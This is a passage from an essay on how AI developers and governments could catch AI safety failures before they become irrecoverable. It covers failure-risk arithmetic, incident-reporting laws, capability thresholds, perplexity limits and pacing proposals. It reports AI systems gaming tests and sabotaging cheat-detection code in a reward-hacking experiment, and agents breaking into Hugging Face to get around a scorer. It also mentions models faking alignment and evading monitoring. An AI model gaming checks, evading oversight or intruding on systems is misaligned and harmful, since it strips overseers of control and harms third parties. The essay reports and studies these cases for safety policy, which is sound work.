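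The handover could be the most important of these. Once AI systems do the research, people may not be able to check it. A misaligned system could produce work that looked excellent but made its successors pursue its aims. By the time anything visibly went wrong, people might have given up the ability to correct it, much as Viking 1's engineers lost the use of the antenna they needed to send a repair.

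This may not be far off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that automated research by Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The commenter from the AI Futures Project expects several critical tries during this period, because the first AI systems that can deceive their developers probably won't be able to solve alignment permanently. Each generation would then have to align the next. In some of his group's wargames, the AI systems told company chiefs that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time, but the chiefs overruled them because rivals were close behind. This is weak evidence about real companies, since a wargame mostly reflects what its designers and players expect. The Navy did, however,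 make a similar choice about the Thresher's pipe joints.

He thinks people would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through one critical try if the only difficulties were its newness and their usual optimism about their own projects. With two independent tries, the chance that at least one fails would be 56 percent. The combined risk would probably be somewhat lower, because a method that worked once would be more likely to work again. But he also thinks secrecy, poor understanding of AI and especially the race will make each try much harder. He puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if developers go ahead as they now plan.

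### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic can show how much depends on whether the first serious failure is survivable. The inputs here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values. Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure in each generation of AI models, and let *q* be the chance that such a failure is irrecoverable. The chance that *n* generations pass without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It follows that:

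chance that the first serious failure comes within *n* generations and is irrecoverable = *q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

For ten generations, this gives:

| Chance of a serious failure per generation (*p*) | If 5% of failures are irrecoverable | If 50% are irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 45% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 9% |

If *p* is 20 percent, the chance of at least one serious failure in the ten generations is 89 percent. If only 5 percent of failures are irrecoverable, people will probably survive the first one and can reform afterward, as the Navy and NASA did. If half are irrecoverable, waiting for the first failure before reforming carries a nearly even chance of irrecoverable disaster.

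Safety work done beforehand cuts *p* from 20 percent to 2 percent, which lowers the risk in the worse case from 45 percent to 9 percent. The risk falls only about fivefold, although *p* falls tenfold, because at 20 percent per generation a failure within ten generations was already close to certain.

A constant *q* is unrealistic, though. An AI system that can barely write a working program is very unlikely to do irreversible harm, while one that runs power grids and armies might. Suppose *q* starts at 5 percent in the first generation and rises by 5 percentage points each generation, reaching 50 percent in the tenth. The chance that a first serious failure happens within those ten generations and is irrecoverable is 17 percent if *p* is 20 percent, and about 5 percent if *p* is 2 percent.

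When *q* rises like this, an early failure is worth much more than a late one. The next table compares a survivable failure in the second generation with one in the eighth. It assumes that reform after either failure cuts *p* from 20 percent to 2 percent in every later generation up to the tenth:

| | Failure in generation 2 | Failure in generation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people can recover from it | 90% | 60% |
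| Chance of a later irrecoverable failure without reform | 42% | 18% |
| Chance of a later irrecoverable failure with reform | 5% | 2% |

People are more likely to survive the early failure than the late one, and its lessons protect eight later generations instead of two. Reform after the early failure lowers the risk by 37 percentage points, compared with 16 after the late failure.

The table leaves out a disadvantage of the early failure that Yudkowsky stresses. The second generation resembles the tenth less closely than the eighth does, so the lessons of an early failure may carry over less well. If reform after the early failure cut *p* only to 11 percent, half the improvement in the table, the later risk would fall from 42 percent to 25 percent. That is still a larger reduction than the late failure would bring even if all its lessons carried over. If none of the early failure's lessons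 carried over, it would not reduce the later risk.

The failure also has to be visible. If a developer doesn't notice it, hides it or explains it away, *p* does not change. A superficial safety measure could increase the risk of an irrecoverable failure. For example, if developers train models in a way that prevents every serious failure in the first five generations but has no effect on the next five, nobody has a reason to reform until the sixth generation, when 30 percent of failures are irrecoverable. If people would otherwise have reformed after the first survivable failure, the measure raises the total chance of an irrecoverable failure within ten generations from 20 percent to 26 percent.

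This is a reason to find out why a model misbehaved before training the behavior away, and to learn from the survivable incidents of 2026, since getting the same information later may involve much more harm. It does not justify allowing early failures on purpose. If developers cut *p* to 2 percent from the start, the total chance is about 5 percent, much lower than if they wait to learn from a failure.

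## AI safety measures that do not wait for a disaster

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's engineers knew that the cabin could burn, Congress accepted a long delay, and George Low had the final say over every change to the spacecraft. AI developers and governments that don't want to wait for a disaster need other ways to reveal flaws, justify delay and give someone the authority to insist on changes.

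### Making models misbehave on purpose

Farnborough's engineers found the Comet's weakness by bursting a cabin in a tank, where it could not hurt anyone. AI researchers can similarly train a contained model to misbehave, then study how the fault arose and whether their methods can detect or remove it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test early so that it appears to have passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real tasks from Anthropic's training program, choosing tasks they knew it could cheat on.

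The model learned to cheat, as the researchers intended, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained it to. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned.

Standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversation but left it misaligned in some agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting helped more. The model still cheated, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers think it had been learning to associate cheating with misalignment in general, and that the permission broke this link.

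They had found a fault and a partial remedy without harming anyone, but related faults still reached real systems. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way around a scorer. Anthropic, which has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, said in December 2026 that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). An experiment can show a company what to look for, but someone still has to check every environment, and companies in a race have little time to do so.

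The researchers arranged the cheating, so the failure may not resemble one that arises by accident, but they did not arrange the sabotage, which surprised them. Experiments like this also let researchers test their detection methods on a fault they already know is there. They are less helpful for studying a system that could recognize the experiment and hide its aims, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

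### Reporting incidents and near misses

A near miss at one company can protect others only if they hear about it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington while descending to land, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the near miss. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for American aviation. The system removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. Pilots have less reason to fear reporting to NASA because it does not regulate airlines.

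California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is an early version of such a system for AI. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

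These definitions mostly require that someone has already been harmed. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake.

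The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to its AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property

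The five-day category seems to fit the Hugging Face attack quite well. But the Act's own definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, so an escape that a company stops before it causes harm might not count.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what companies have reported so far. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see. The state's first summary is due in 2027. Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 therefore comes from company announcements, victims and a few outside investigations. Australia waited about three months to hear about the breach of its Medicare portal, much longer than either system's deadlines would have allowed if they had applied.

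Developers can object that detailed reports would help competitors and hackers, or give plaintiffs evidence for lawsuits. Keeping the reports confidential would address much of this, but it would also prevent other developers from learning from them. One compromise, modeled on the aviation system, is for an agency that doesn't punish anyone to pass on the technical lesson without naming the company. That would be harder in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess which one had failed.

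New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). In *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Chen (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The Soviet Union and the United States had no such hotline when Valentin Bondarenko died in an oxygen fire.

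### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

With a capability threshold, a developer decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without certain safeguards. It then tests each new model for those abilities and holds back any model that has them until the safeguards are ready. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one possible test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds.

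In August, OpenAI announced a two-week training pause, partly because a new model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. This suggests that a threshold can justify delay before a disaster. But companies write these rules themselves and can change them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

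In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead. His argument has some merit, because a careful company that drops out may leave the race to careless ones. But it also implies that such promises are least likely to hold when competition is closest, which is when people would most need them.

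Thresholds also depend on good tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold may stop too early or too late.

### A shared limit on intelligence

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the whole industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify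 a first limit, a penalty or who would check compliance.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and:

perplexity = *e*^loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that falling perplexity explains much of the progress in AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Pachocki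 expects another set of transformative abilities when the loss, as OpenAI measures it, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he argued that loss makes a poor limit by itself. It measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterward. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

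| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misalignment. He would also track the finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the numbers.

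Kaplan works for a competitor, but independent analysts share some of his concerns. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project give an extreme example of cheating. A model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity, because −ln(0) is infinite, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, so a simple comparison of perplexity would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. An outside body could probably fix this by testing every model on the same text and measuring the loss per character.

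Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when the limit rises. Companies would keep finding better training methods while they waited, and could then use them all at once. Someone might also steal the methods. Even so, they support a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. Delay now would be worthwhile unless faster progress later outweighed it, and people could improve an imperfect standard once it existed. That seems right, provided companies don't use compliance with the first version as a reason to ignore what it misses.

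### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate stop. The letter is evidence that some employees thought their companies could not pace development on their own.

Amodei (2026) made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September, arguing that abilities should grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In November he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes its five parts:

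- **Risk assessments:** Companies would assess a frontier model when they started training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing:** Government or licensed testers could block a release or internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Outsiders would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do.
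- **A waiting period:** Companies could not immediately use a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain abilities unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period would address recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one, faster each time. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and says no incident prompted the delay.

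Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once AI could improve itself, it would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months. The delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

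METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's embedded evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A government inspector might see the same evidence and, unlike METR, have the power to act on it.

In December 2026 Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules that would benefit itself. The suspicion is reasonable because a large company can pay for audits more easily than a newcomer that has just reached the frontier, and Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China, where some of his competitors are. But the rules would not apply to small companies far behind the frontier,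 and they would let the government stop Anthropic's own training. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of capture by keeping companies out of decisions about who may test them and where to set the limits.

The best argument against delay is that it also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Another is that a less careful rival might catch up. Parekh reports that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. Amodei opposes a general pause for both reasons, and because he believes people can build AI safely. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of an American company's lead over its nearest rival, so he would need the law to cover all American companies.

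### When a rival does not comply

A cautious developer could run experiments and report its failures even if its competitors did neither, because neither takes much time. Slowing down alone is much more costly. The measures also differ in whether a developer could abandon them if its rivals didn't comply:

| Measure | Would it still bind a developer whose rival did not comply? | Does it commit resources to alignment research? |
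|---|---|---|
| Laboratory failures | No, developers run them by choice | Yes, but developers choose how much |
| California and EU reporting laws | Yes, for the incidents they cover | No |
| Developers' own thresholds | Only until the developer revises them | Partly, when a threshold requires better safeguards |
| OpenAI's shared limits | No, because nobody would enforce them yet | No fixed amount |
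| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Only while Anthropic chooses | No, though safety staff can use the model during the wait |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes, if Congress passed it, but it might not reach rivals abroad | No fixed amount |

The reporting laws bind companies now but don't slow them down. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which is small compared with what a leading developer might lose through delay. A federal law that could block training would be much stronger, but AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. President Trump could still veto a bill, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects only light rules to survive.

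A strong American law could not stop a Chinese company, but it could remove American companies' excuse that another American company would take the lead, and it would give the United States something to offer in negotiations. To slow a race between the two countries, each would also need a way to check that the other was complying.

Anthropic has made the clearest commitment of staff to safety while AI failures are still survivable. Parekh reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. This puts the company at a disadvantage in a race, and it came before any disaster. But Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, and moving staff to security does not necessarily advance alignment research.

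The other proposals would mostly provide time and leave companies to decide how to use it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. The company could use the rest for safety work or for running its products, so a limit alone would not guarantee any alignment research. A rule could reserve a minimum share of computing power for that research, but companies would then have a reason to relabel other work as alignment. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power. If auditors checked those figures, outsiders could at least see how much of the time gained by slowing down went into making the next model safer.
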